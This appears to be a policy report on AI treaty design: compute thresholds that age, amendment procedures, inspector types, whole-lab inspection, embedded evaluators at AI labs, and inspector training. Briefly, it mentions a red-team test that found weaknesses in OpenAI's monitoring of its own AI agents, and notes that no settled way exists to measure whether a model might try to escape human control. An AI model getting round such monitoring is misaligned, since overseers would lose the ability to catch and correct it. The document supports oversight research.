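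The convention on nuclear accident warnings, drafted after Chernobyl, needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. Enough governments gave their final consent by signing, so it took effect on October 27, 1986, a month after its adoption, according to the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions* (1986). A separate clause let any state declare that it would apply the convention provisionally while its parliament considered it.

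Both choices could appear in one AI agreement. A duty to report incidents could take effect once three countries join, since each report is useful to whoever receives it. Limits on training could be in a separate part that takes effect only after the countries with most of the world's AI chips ratify it. The Montreal Protocol similarly required ratification from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled gases. Under this arrangement, the United States could block the limits but not the reporting.

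### A threshold that many new models miss

Speed also matters because definitions lose their effect while diplomats talk. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI uses. To keep catching equally capable models, a threshold that starts at T₀ would have to fall after t years to

T = T₀ ÷ 3ᵗ

If a treaty took six months from the start of drafting to taking effect, a number chosen at the start would be 1.7 times too high by the end. It would be 14 times too high after 29 months, the time the landmine treaty took, and more than 50 times too high after the three and a half years the Montreal Protocol took.

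Some American state laws already have outdated definitions of a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to the actual figures.

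Counting the computing differently would not bring these models back within the legal definitions. California's law counts the computing used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes afterwards. New York's and Illinois's nearly identical definitions presumably require the same count. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figure also includes this later training. A model below the threshold on Kaplan's count is therefore below it on California's too.

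Anthropic has not said which models these are. A commenter on the same page guesses that Mythos and Fable are above the threshold and several Opus models are below it. If so, the law still covers the most worrying model of 2026, but not the models slightly behind it. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer because of its larger models, but it would not have to disclose a risk assessment before releasing the smaller ones.

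The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, including fine-tuning before release. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, another company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Someone could remove a model's safety training with far less computing. The Act is more flexible than the state laws in one respect, since the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold and can change the threshold.

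None of these counts includes the computing a model uses when it runs. A developer can also cheaply give a small model some of a large model's abilities by training it to imitate the large one. New York's legislature tried to address this in the bill it passed in June 2025 by covering some models made this way if they cost more than $5 million.

backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion from Kaplan's figures, that unmonitored computers may soon be enough to build dangerous models, and perhaps already are. For now this seems too pessimistic. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 13,000 H100 chips running for three months, and 10²⁵ take about 1,300. Both are far above the 16 chips at which MIRI's registration duty begins, and either run would break its training cap. Kaplan's figures are bad news for laws that start at 10²⁶, and less so for stricter treaties. He still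 calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic suggested in June for federal law, would make the definition last about two years longer at the same rate of progress. A treaty could instead lower the threshold automatically every year, but the drafters would have to predict the rate of progress. Over three years, the threshold would have to be divided by 8 if the annual improvement is twofold, and by 64 if it is fourfold.

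Another possibility is to measure something closer to what a model can do. In November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model predicts each next piece of text about as well as someone guessing among eight equally likely options.

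A limit on loss would not become outdated in the same way, because it would still apply if a better algorithm reached the same loss with a tenth of the computing. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science, so two models could have the same loss and very different abilities. Kaplan supports work on shared measures, and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, but he thinks a complete system would have to make up for drawbacks like this.

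### Keeping a definition current

When negotiators in other fields knew a definition would go out of date, one technique was to leave it to a technical body. The 1972 convention on dumping waste at sea forbids states to dump high-level radioactive waste and leaves the definition of that waste to the IAEA. Watanabe records that the agency produced a provisional definition in 1974 and revised it in 1978 and 1985. States did not have to ratify a new treaty each time. The drawback is that governments hand a decision with large consequences to officials they do not control, which the United States would find harder to accept for AI chips than for waste. The body must also work faster than the IAEA did, because a threshold for AI could become 81 times too high in four years.

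Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention keep more of that power. Its lists of dangerous chemicals are in an annex that they can change through a simplified procedure. In March 2018 attackers in Britain used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on the lists. The members added these agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That would be slow for AI. But the attack was already illegal, because the convention forbids anyone to use any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The lists mainly determine what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check.

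Drafters of an AI treaty could copy that division. The main text would contain a general ban on training or releasing models with certain dangerous abilities, and a compute threshold in an annex would determine only who has to report and admit inspectors. If the threshold became outdated, monitoring would weaken, but dangerous models would still be illegal.

Tacit acceptance speeds up amendments by counting a member's silence as consent. Under the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the members had formally accepted it. Members agreed on six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances. Under the 1974 version, most technical amendments take effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members that together have half of the world's merchant shipping. That date is usually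 at least 18 months after adoption. The procedure also lets a government change its country's obligations without a parliamentary vote, and a small state may miss the deadline for objecting. A member that objects in time is not bound, so under an AI treaty with this procedure, the United States or China could exempt itself from a lower threshold by objecting in writing.

Conditional treaties depend on capability-based triggers, which avoid outdated numbers for inputs such as computing but can lead to disputes over measurement. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, regardless of their design. That definition worked for three decades, until the United States said a new Russian missile could fly more than 500 kilometres and Russia denied it. Their joint commission failed to settle this and other complaints,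 and the treaty collapsed in 2019. A missile's range is far easier to measure than a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, so such disputes could arise much sooner under an AI treaty of this kind.

Vague words last even longer. Diplomats sometimes use what Mayhew and colleagues call "constructive ambiguity", which lets each side read a text in its own way. Mayhew and colleagues consider it risky, and most useful on side issues. The Chernobyl convention set no numerical threshold for "radiological safety significance", so it has never had to update one. The drawback, as Italy complained, is that a government with an accident to hide is the first to decide what the words mean. A treaty that required reports of "significant" AI incidents would likewise let developers and their governments be the first to decide which incidents are significant.

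When a treaty has an expiry date, the parties have to negotiate again if they want its limits to continue. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran for ten years from 2011, and the parties extended it once for five. It expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Relations were bad by then, and the limits ended without either party having to break or leave the treaty. An AI treaty could reduce this danger by letting only the threshold expire, and stating that a much lower one applies if the parties fail to agree on a successor. Governments that wanted looser rules would then have a reason to negotiate, but also a reason not to join.

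Review conferences are the mildest remedy. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold one every five years, and the first, in 1975, started the process that led to the convention on guarding nuclear material. But the participants seek consensus, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. The failed meeting in Geneva was also a review conference. A fixed date guarantees a discussion, but five years is far too long to wait when models change every few months.

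### Several narrow treaties

Several agreements can divide this work between them. Some advocates of an AI treaty point out that no comprehensive agreement ever covered nuclear weapons. States banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963 and agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Later treaties covered missile defences, medium-range missiles and long-range arsenals. The details differed, but governments broadly shared the aim of avoiding nuclear war. In these advocates' view, governments first agree on an aim and then work out rules for whichever part they can settle, so it is not too early to discuss an AI treaty just because nobody knows the exact rules.

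The United States and the Soviet Union first discussed ending all nuclear tests but, as Mayhew and colleagues explain, could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. In 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could check with its own intelligence. Participants in a recent workshop for diplomats and officials in Vienna took a similar view of verification, preferring a narrow agreement that states could achieve to a comprehensive one that they could not.

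Narrow treaties also become outdated independently, so an agreement on reporting incidents would still work if a compute threshold in a separate treaty became useless. But narrow treaties leave gaps that states use. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests, so the nuclear powers moved their testing underground, where they carried out most of the nuclear tests in history. A treaty that limited only the first stage of training would give developers a similar reason to do more in the later stages.

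The nuclear comparison also depends on governments sharing an aim. The pandemic negotiators never agreed on what their treaty was for, and ended with few firm commitments. In AI, many governments say they want to prevent disasters, but the Trump administration also wants to keep the US lead over China. A duty to report incidents requires the least of governments that disagree in this way. For example, the United States and China can use their planned channel for AI incidents without first agreeing on what a frontier model is.

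## Who would inspect AI developers, and what they could see

When one government reports an AI incident to another, it decides what to include. Such reports may be enough for sharing information, but a state that limits its own developers will want inspectors who can find out what its rival left out. Past treaties have used several kinds of inspector. For AI, the choice of inspector affects how much they would see and who would believe them.

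### Four kinds of inspector

States can inspect each other. Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, to check what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government could rely on its own staff but had to let a rival's employees live next to a military site.

A treaty can also create its own inspectorate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 international civil servants who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government can't easily dismiss their findings as a rival's propaganda. But members must first agree on how to set up, staff and pay for the new body.

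Members can avoid some of that work by using an existing body, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the IAEA. The agency was already eleven years old when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. It now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, but its inspectors are experts on nuclear material, not AI training.

Governments can also inspect domestic companies under national law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Congress could create similar posts at AI companies without consulting China, but China would have little reason to believe what American officials reported about OpenAI.

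### What past treaties chose

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, about 60 professionals, students and early-career researchers spent two days studying what people designing AI agreements might learn from it. Two teams then wrote about the same 99 arrangements for checking compliance, which date from 1959 to 2015. One treaty can contain several such arrangements.

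The database records who carries out each check and whether the agreement has two parties or more than two. It also records how much inspectors may see, from a single item to a whole area, and the purpose of the check, such as verifying an initial declaration or responding to a challenge.

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that states inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral arrangements, or 95 percent, but in only 53 percent of multilateral ones. A body created by the treaty did the checking in 26 percent of multilateral arrangements, and an existing outside body in 21 percent. One reason states inspect each other less often under multilateral agreements is that 100 states, for example, form 4,950 pairs, far too many to arrange separate inspections for each.

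International bodies ran only 21 percent of all arrangements but handled 9 of the 13 challenge arrangements. They used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

These figures show what negotiators agreed to, but not whether inspection rights were used or whether inspectors caught anyone. For example, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. The 99 arrangements are also not independent, because the same American and Soviet officials negotiated several treaties and reused earlier terms. The figures also exclude proposals that failed because governments could not agree on inspectors, and those may be the most useful cases for AI.

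The two write-ups also give different numbers of treaties, with Andersson Sundén and colleagues counting 33 and Chennery and colleagues counting 31. Neither group explains the difference, but it does not affect the shares, which are based on the 99 arrangements.

Their advice differs more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, and oppose giving the job to the IAEA. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing their own laboratories, and prepare an international body for later. They disagree partly because Andersson Sundén and colleagues assume that a multilateral treaty already exists, whereas Chennery and colleagues ask what to do in the near term. Until there is a treaty, starting with national oversight is more practical. But arms control treaties provide little evidence about how well a government inspects its own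 companies, so the case for national oversight has to rest on evidence from banking, nuclear power and similar industries.

### Whole-lab inspection

An agreement between only the United States and China would fit the older pattern of states inspecting each other. AI Frontiers published a detailed plan for this on August 5, 2026, a week after the employees' statement. The two countries could agree, for example, that AI agents may not carry out AI research without human supervision.

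Each country would first station inspectors inside the other's frontier companies and data centres. The inspectors would work alongside staff and could examine the hardware by hand.

The companies would then give inspectors read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Inspectors would see roughly what a company's head of security sees. According to the plan, this would be easy to set up because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments. Nobody could read all of these records, so inspectors would use AI agents to search for entries that a person should check.

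Inspectors enforcing the ban would start with the jobs that use the most computing. If a huge job was logged as routine testing, an inspector could read the code and ask the engineer who started it what it was for. Inspectors could also measure how long agents work without supervision and check which skills the company's training data is meant to improve, neither of which a compute threshold can show.

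All of this covers projects that inspectors know about. To find hidden ones, they would collect production and sales records from the leading chipmakers and compare the total number of chips with the number at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity records would provide a further check.

The count would have to be very accurate. Suppose the records show that 5 million advanced chips went to one country, and inspectors can account for all but 50,000. They have found 99 percent of the chips. But if each missing chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as MIRI assumes, together they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in

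10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

If MIRI's estimate of chip smuggling into China is right, inspectors there would start with a gap in their records at least twice as large as this one.

Other researchers partly support the plan's central claim that inspectors do not need new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. They also recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because a state can hide a building and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

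In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list interviews and whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to being ready for use, but call their effectiveness unclear. Interviews fail if those involved can lie convincingly, and whistleblowing fails if a project has few participants and all of them are loyal.

Whole-lab inspection would probably work well against a company that was cheating alone. To hide a large project, managers would have to keep thousands of messages, logs and power readings consistent, and hope that no employee talked. A government could hide a project more easily by moving it to a military site, staffing it with people who have never worked at an inspected company, and using smuggled chips. The inspection plan would then depend almost entirely on the chip count.

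### Inspections that no state has to request

Someone must also decide when to inspect undeclared sites. Under most treaties, this requires one member to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that members tend not to request these challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. The researchers propose continuous monitoring, with inspections that start automatically when the data look wrong.

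The proposed Global AI Monitoring Network would collect electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and whatever data companies volunteer. It borrows from the organisation set up to monitor the 1996 nuclear test ban, which has a network of 337 facilities. Inspectors would still make routine visits to the most important AI sites, and a member could request an inspection.

Suppose an operator has declared that its data centre only runs finished models for office workers. The centre's power use should rise in the morning and fall at night. If it ran at full load day and night for three weeks, the treaty would require an inspection without any government having to make an accusation.

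The same pattern could have an innocent cause, such as customers who leave AI agents working overnight. If the network checked 1,000 sites every week, it would make 52,000 checks a year. A false alarm rate of 1 percent would cause 520 needless inspections, and 0.1 percent would cause 52. Inspectors would still need the host to let them in. Each visit would expose some of the host's secrets, so governments would argue about the alarm settings before they signed.

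Power data alone are a weak basis for an alarm. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell from power use what chips are doing if a state were trying to hide it, though temporary access to the code might help. Automatic triggers therefore seem better at finding an undeclared site than at catching a forbidden project at a declared one.

Intelligence agencies would probably do some of the monitoring, with satellites and intercepted signals. Ten provisions in the Uppsala database forbid states from interfering with this kind of monitoring, and all ten are in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think similar protection would be useful in a multilateral AI treaty.

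### Three ways to check a claim

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the United States and China could check each other's commitments. Its twelve authors include Chinese scholars such as Wang Dong and Lu Chuanying, and Christoph Winter of LawAI. The paper first turns broad aims into specific, checkable claims. For example, an inspector could test the claim that no training run at a certain site used more than 10²⁵ operations, whereas "We develop AI safely" is too vague to test.

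They then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they consider complementary. Other researchers have described roughly similar methods. For the claim about 10²⁵ operations, oversight would mean people reading the site's records and questioning its staff. A proof could be a tamper-evident record of the computation, or a rerun of part of it. Infrastructure could include devices fitted to the chips or the building, such as power meters.

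Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three that use hardware and three that use people. They explain that a combination is attractive because each layer could eventually detect a violation by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But the hardware layers need much more development and testing, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until that is done.

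Shih and colleagues likewise say the methods differ in maturity. They think finding arrangements that both countries could accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and companies. The governments might accept different methods, since the one that gives one government the most assurance may expose the other's most valuable secrets.

### Three inspections or seven

That conflict helped defeat a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government feared that they would also spy. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, but the US government wanted seven.

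*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a seismologist. Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 3 percent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 7 percent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the likeliest sites, but no calculation could determine how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

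Some of the doubt helped the ban's opponents. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed this would be fairly easy and treated any chance of it as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters replied that digging the cavity would be difficult and that other evidence would probably reveal the test. Both sides made technical arguments, but their underlying disagreement was about how much risk to accept.

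AI chips are harder to monitor than missile silos but easier to monitor than biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose. Biological weapons can be made in the same fermenters as beer or vaccines. A large training cluster is as visible as a silo, but its owner may use it for commercial products, intelligence analysis and military work in the same week. An inspector checking the size of one training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do secret work.

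Daley expects this to become a cycle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Politicians in the rival country then demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI helps inspectors detect cheating, but it can make the problem worse because it also helps them extract secrets from data that looked harmless, including data they collected years earlier.

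Daley's main remedy is what he calls "filterability". Inspectors would receive only the answer they need, and the inspected country could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. For example, a device might report that a run stayed below 10²⁵ operations without revealing anything about the model. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. He wants companies, agencies and independent scientists to start joint tests before governments fix their positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

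A less demanding agreement would also help. Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance and let inspectors monitor them, without limiting the size of the runs. Each country would get some warning of what the other was building, and would have less reason to hide its own runs because they would be legal. A country that expected a permanent advantage from getting ahead would still refuse.

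### Do company secrets leak anyway?

AI Frontiers responds to the worry about spying by arguing that rivals can already get most of these secrets. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal messaging systems that many colleagues can read. A foreign government could also bribe or threaten an employee, or break into the network. If this is right, inspectors would learn little that their government could not learn already.

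Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports a weaker version of this claim. It argues that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical measures related to AI capabilities. But knowing how performance improves with more computing is very different from reading a competitor's code every day. Whole-lab inspection would give a rival government legal and continuous access to code, plans and private discussions, whereas spies usually get only fragments and may be caught.

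Developers act as though they still have secrets to protect. When a House of Commons committee asked about Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4 to give the committee the full report (White, 2026). White accepts in the letter that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off. Anthropic would be very unlikely to volunteer to show Chinese inspectors evidence that it withheld from a committee of a friendly parliament.

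The losses would also be unequal. If American companies are ahead, Chinese inspectors would learn more from them than American inspectors would learn in return. The claim also depends on poor security, because a company that had protected its secrets from spies would have more to lose by admitting inspectors.

The argument is most convincing for facts that outsiders can already estimate, such as how many chips a company has, and least convincing for source code. An agreement would therefore be easier to reach if inspectors started with computing records and could ask for code only when those records contained discrepancies.

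### What outsiders can see today

Developers have begun to let outsiders in voluntarily. Amodei promised in September to admit evaluators to Anthropic. They are meant to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

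Evaluators want to be present during training because some dangers appear long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much too early for tests of a finished model to have caught it.

An earlier exercise had shown the value of deeper access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks at OpenAI, from July 21 to August 11, testing how the company monitors its own AI agents. They could read internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring.

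METR's access at Anthropic has grown as well. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the internal version of the company's August report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. A METR team began to receive employee-like access on October 15, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace.

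OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements for four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms differ considerably.

| Arrangement | Length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Continuing | "Employee-like" | Anthropic can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
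| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more than first agreed. But Transluce takes no payment and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions it works under. These explanations let readers judge how much weight to give Apollo's conclusions, even if they cannot see all the evidence.

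The rules on talking to staff are the most restrictive. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to reveal something managers were hiding would have to do it with the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

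*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible groups, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right. The pilots are even further from whole-lab inspection, which would give inspectors access to every message and any employee, with or without the company's consent.

More access would not solve every problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions about development. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) raises a more basic concern, that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An inspector with full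 access to OpenAI's systems could confirm that the company ran all the tests it had promised and still not know whether the model was safe. It is much easier to check how many operations a training run used, or whether agents worked overnight without supervision, so the first inspectors would probably have to enforce rules about things like these.

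## How inspectors would be trained, accredited and kept

A treaty can give inspectors access to a company's training logs, but the inspectors also have to know what to look for. Existing inspectorates hire trained professionals, such as chemists and reactor engineers, and teach them to inspect. Teaching them has taken from seven weeks to two years, depending on the budget and how soon recruits had to work alone.

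### Six months at the IAEA

In 2001 the IAEA asked applicants for inspector posts to have a relevant degree and at least six years of nuclear experience, or ten for a more senior grade (IAEA Bulletin, 2001). According to an undated IAEA account, about 250 people apply each year and the agency hires 15 to 25.

Recruits learn to audit a plant's nuclear material accounts, use cameras and seals, and measure material without damaging it. They then practise at a reactor, where they check the records and the fuel and write up the visit as they would a real inspection. Experienced colleagues supervise their first assignments, and each recruit has a mentor for a year.

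The introductory course took ten weeks in 2001 and three months by 2010 (IAEA Bulletin, 2010). It now takes six months, probably partly because the job has become harder. Inspectors once mainly checked what states had declared, but since the 1990s they have also had to look for what states have hidden. By 2001 the agency had added a separate course in observation, which taught inspectors to notice and remember buildings or equipment that didn't fit a state's declaration.

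Each six-month IAEA training class has only 11 people. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA held 78 training sessions for its inspectors and other staff, 34 of them outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities in member states. An AI inspectorate would likewise need to borrow a working data centre for training. Frontier developers have the most suitable ones, but they also have the most confidential information to protect from trainees.

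### The first chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides the best example of a new inspectorate starting quickly. According to the OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004), 148 candidates began a course on January 12, 1997, 15 weeks before the convention entered into force, and finished on May 20, three weeks after.

Few of the candidates knew much about chemical weapons, so the organisers relied on countries with that expertise. The candidates trained in 14 countries. One was Russia, which ratified the convention only that November, so a government can evidently help train inspectors before it has agreed to admit them.

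That course produced 126 inspectors, according to Voorhoeve and Bustani (1998), in *Opening Ceremony for the Inauguration of OPCW Training Group B*. About 80 more candidates, chosen from over 1,500 applicants, started training in January 1998. By then the OPCW had completed 134 inspections, and some had run into trouble because inspectors and their hosts interpreted the convention differently. The organisation therefore added political judgement to the training. José Bustani, its director-general, also told the recruits to be diplomatic and to watch for remarks that might offend their hosts.

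When the OPCW ran short of money in 2004, it cut the course from about five months to seven weeks. Twenty recruits received 5,000 pages of material, or about 140 for each working day. The OPCW postponed training for challenge inspections. It expected the shorter course to work because each new inspector would join a team with experienced colleagues, which had not been possible in 1997. A new AI inspectorate would also start without experienced inspectors, so it could not safely copy the seven-week course. By 2016 the OPCW had lengthened the course again to 13 weeks, for a class of 12 (OPCW (2016)).

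### Improvising in Iraq

The UN inspections of Iraq began in 1991 with no formal training programme, because nobody had done anything like them before. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and wanted inspectors there immediately. Governments lent scientists, soldiers, computer experts, diplomats and linguists, who prepared together in Bahrain. These teams compared Iraq's declarations with what they found and uncovered programmes that Saddam Hussein had hidden for years.

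They could improvise because governments employed many people who knew about such weapons, and some had spent years negotiating treaties on them. An emergency AI inspection would have fewer experts to draw on. Government institutes that test models have some of the necessary experts, but most people who have run a frontier training project work for the companies inspectors would be checking.

### Rehearsing for the nuclear test ban

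The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, has been developing inspector training since 1997, though the treaty is still not in force. Its "surrogate inspectors" are mostly experts nominated by governments. According to the CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training*, the roster has about 170 people, who stay on it only while their governments still nominate them, their skills are current and they are physically fit.

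Training used to run in long cycles. One three-year cycle included 70 scientists from 44 countries, according to IDN-InDepthNews' *How to Search a 1000 km2 Area to Look for Evidence* (2019). Under the current programme, trainees first take a block of courses covering every part of an inspection, then specialise in the role they would have on a team (CTBTO). New people can join partway through, and existing inspectors return for refreshers.

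The CTBTO occasionally rehearses a whole inspection. The latest rehearsal ran in Namibia from October 10 to November 20, 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Teams searched about 900 square kilometres for sites the organisers had planted. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, puts the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars, very roughly 9 million US dollars.

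AI inspectors could practise in the same way. Organisers would hide a forbidden training run among a data centre's ordinary jobs and give a team a week to find it. Repeating this 20 times with different hiding places would give negotiators a rough detection rate to discuss. No one would have to ship 150 tonnes of equipment, so the exercises could be frequent. The previous full-scale rehearsals for the test ban were in 2008 and 2014. AI inspectors would need to practise more often than that, because skills last practised 12 years ago would be of little use.

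### How American nuclear inspectors qualify

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) trains its inspectors more slowly and lets them start work before they finish training. Its *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives them up to 24 months to qualify.

Basic-level training takes several months. Recruits study the technology as well as objectivity, professional conduct, how to handle allegations, and how the agency investigates and punishes violations, according to the NRC's *Basic Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025). They can then do small parts of an inspection under close supervision. For full qualification, most complete further general training and a specialist track, such as fire protection or cybersecurity, and satisfy a board of managers and inspectors. Candidates for resident inspector posts, who will work permanently at one plant, take a different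 route in which they must carry out selected tasks under pressure in a simulated setting.

The NRC gives people credit for what they already know, and an AI inspectorate should do the same. An engineer who has spent five years running large training jobs doesn't need a month of instruction on how they work, but might need considerably longer to learn how to question a former colleague.

### A syllabus for AI inspectors

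The plans for AI inspection describe what inspectors could see in far more detail than how to train them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list professional staffing among the work still to do. Some subjects in the syllabus below follow from published AI proposals, and others are inferred from nuclear and chemical inspections.

| Subject | What an inspector would practise | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training systems and logs | Matching a job's code, its log and the computing it used | Published: AI Frontiers; Brundage and colleagues |
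| Model evaluation | Repeating a company's tests and recognising a weak one | Published: Brundage and colleagues |
| Chip accounting | Comparing deliveries, registers and a physical count | Published: Scher and colleagues; Krawec |
| Interviewing | Asking an engineer to explain a job, then checking the answer | Published as a method: Baker and colleagues; the exercise is inferred |
| Evidence handling | Copying a log so that both sides can later confirm it is unaltered | Inferred from IAEA sampling |
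| Confidentiality | Working without taking secrets out of the building | Inferred from IAEA and OPCW rules |
| Limits of the mandate | Deciding what to do with a discovery the agreement does not cover | Inferred from OPCW and NRC training |

Chip accounting is the easiest of these to teach because nuclear inspectors already do something similar. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. One tool is the list of all nuclear material at a facility, and its AI equivalent would be a confidential hardware inventory that includes chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates this as hard to introduce soon because a central authority would need the power to demand the lists.

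Suppose a site began the quarter with 100,000 chips, received 12,000, retired 1,500 and sent 500 elsewhere. It should now have 110,000. Inspectors can't open every server, so they check a random sample. If the owner had replaced 1 percent of the chips with dummies, the chance that a sample of n chips would include at least one dummy is roughly

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips were dummies, inspectors would have to check 299 chips, chosen at random, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. If only 0.1 percent were dummies, they would have to check about 3,000. A trainee would learn to choose the sample without letting the owner influence it, and to tell a real chip from a dummy.

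Inspectors would also need training in handling evidence. IAEA inspectors learn how to wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material and handle the samples. An AI inspector would more often copy a log. Software can compute a short code from the copy, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file. If the inspector and the company both sign the hash that day, they can settle any later dispute about whether the copy was edited by recomputing the hash.

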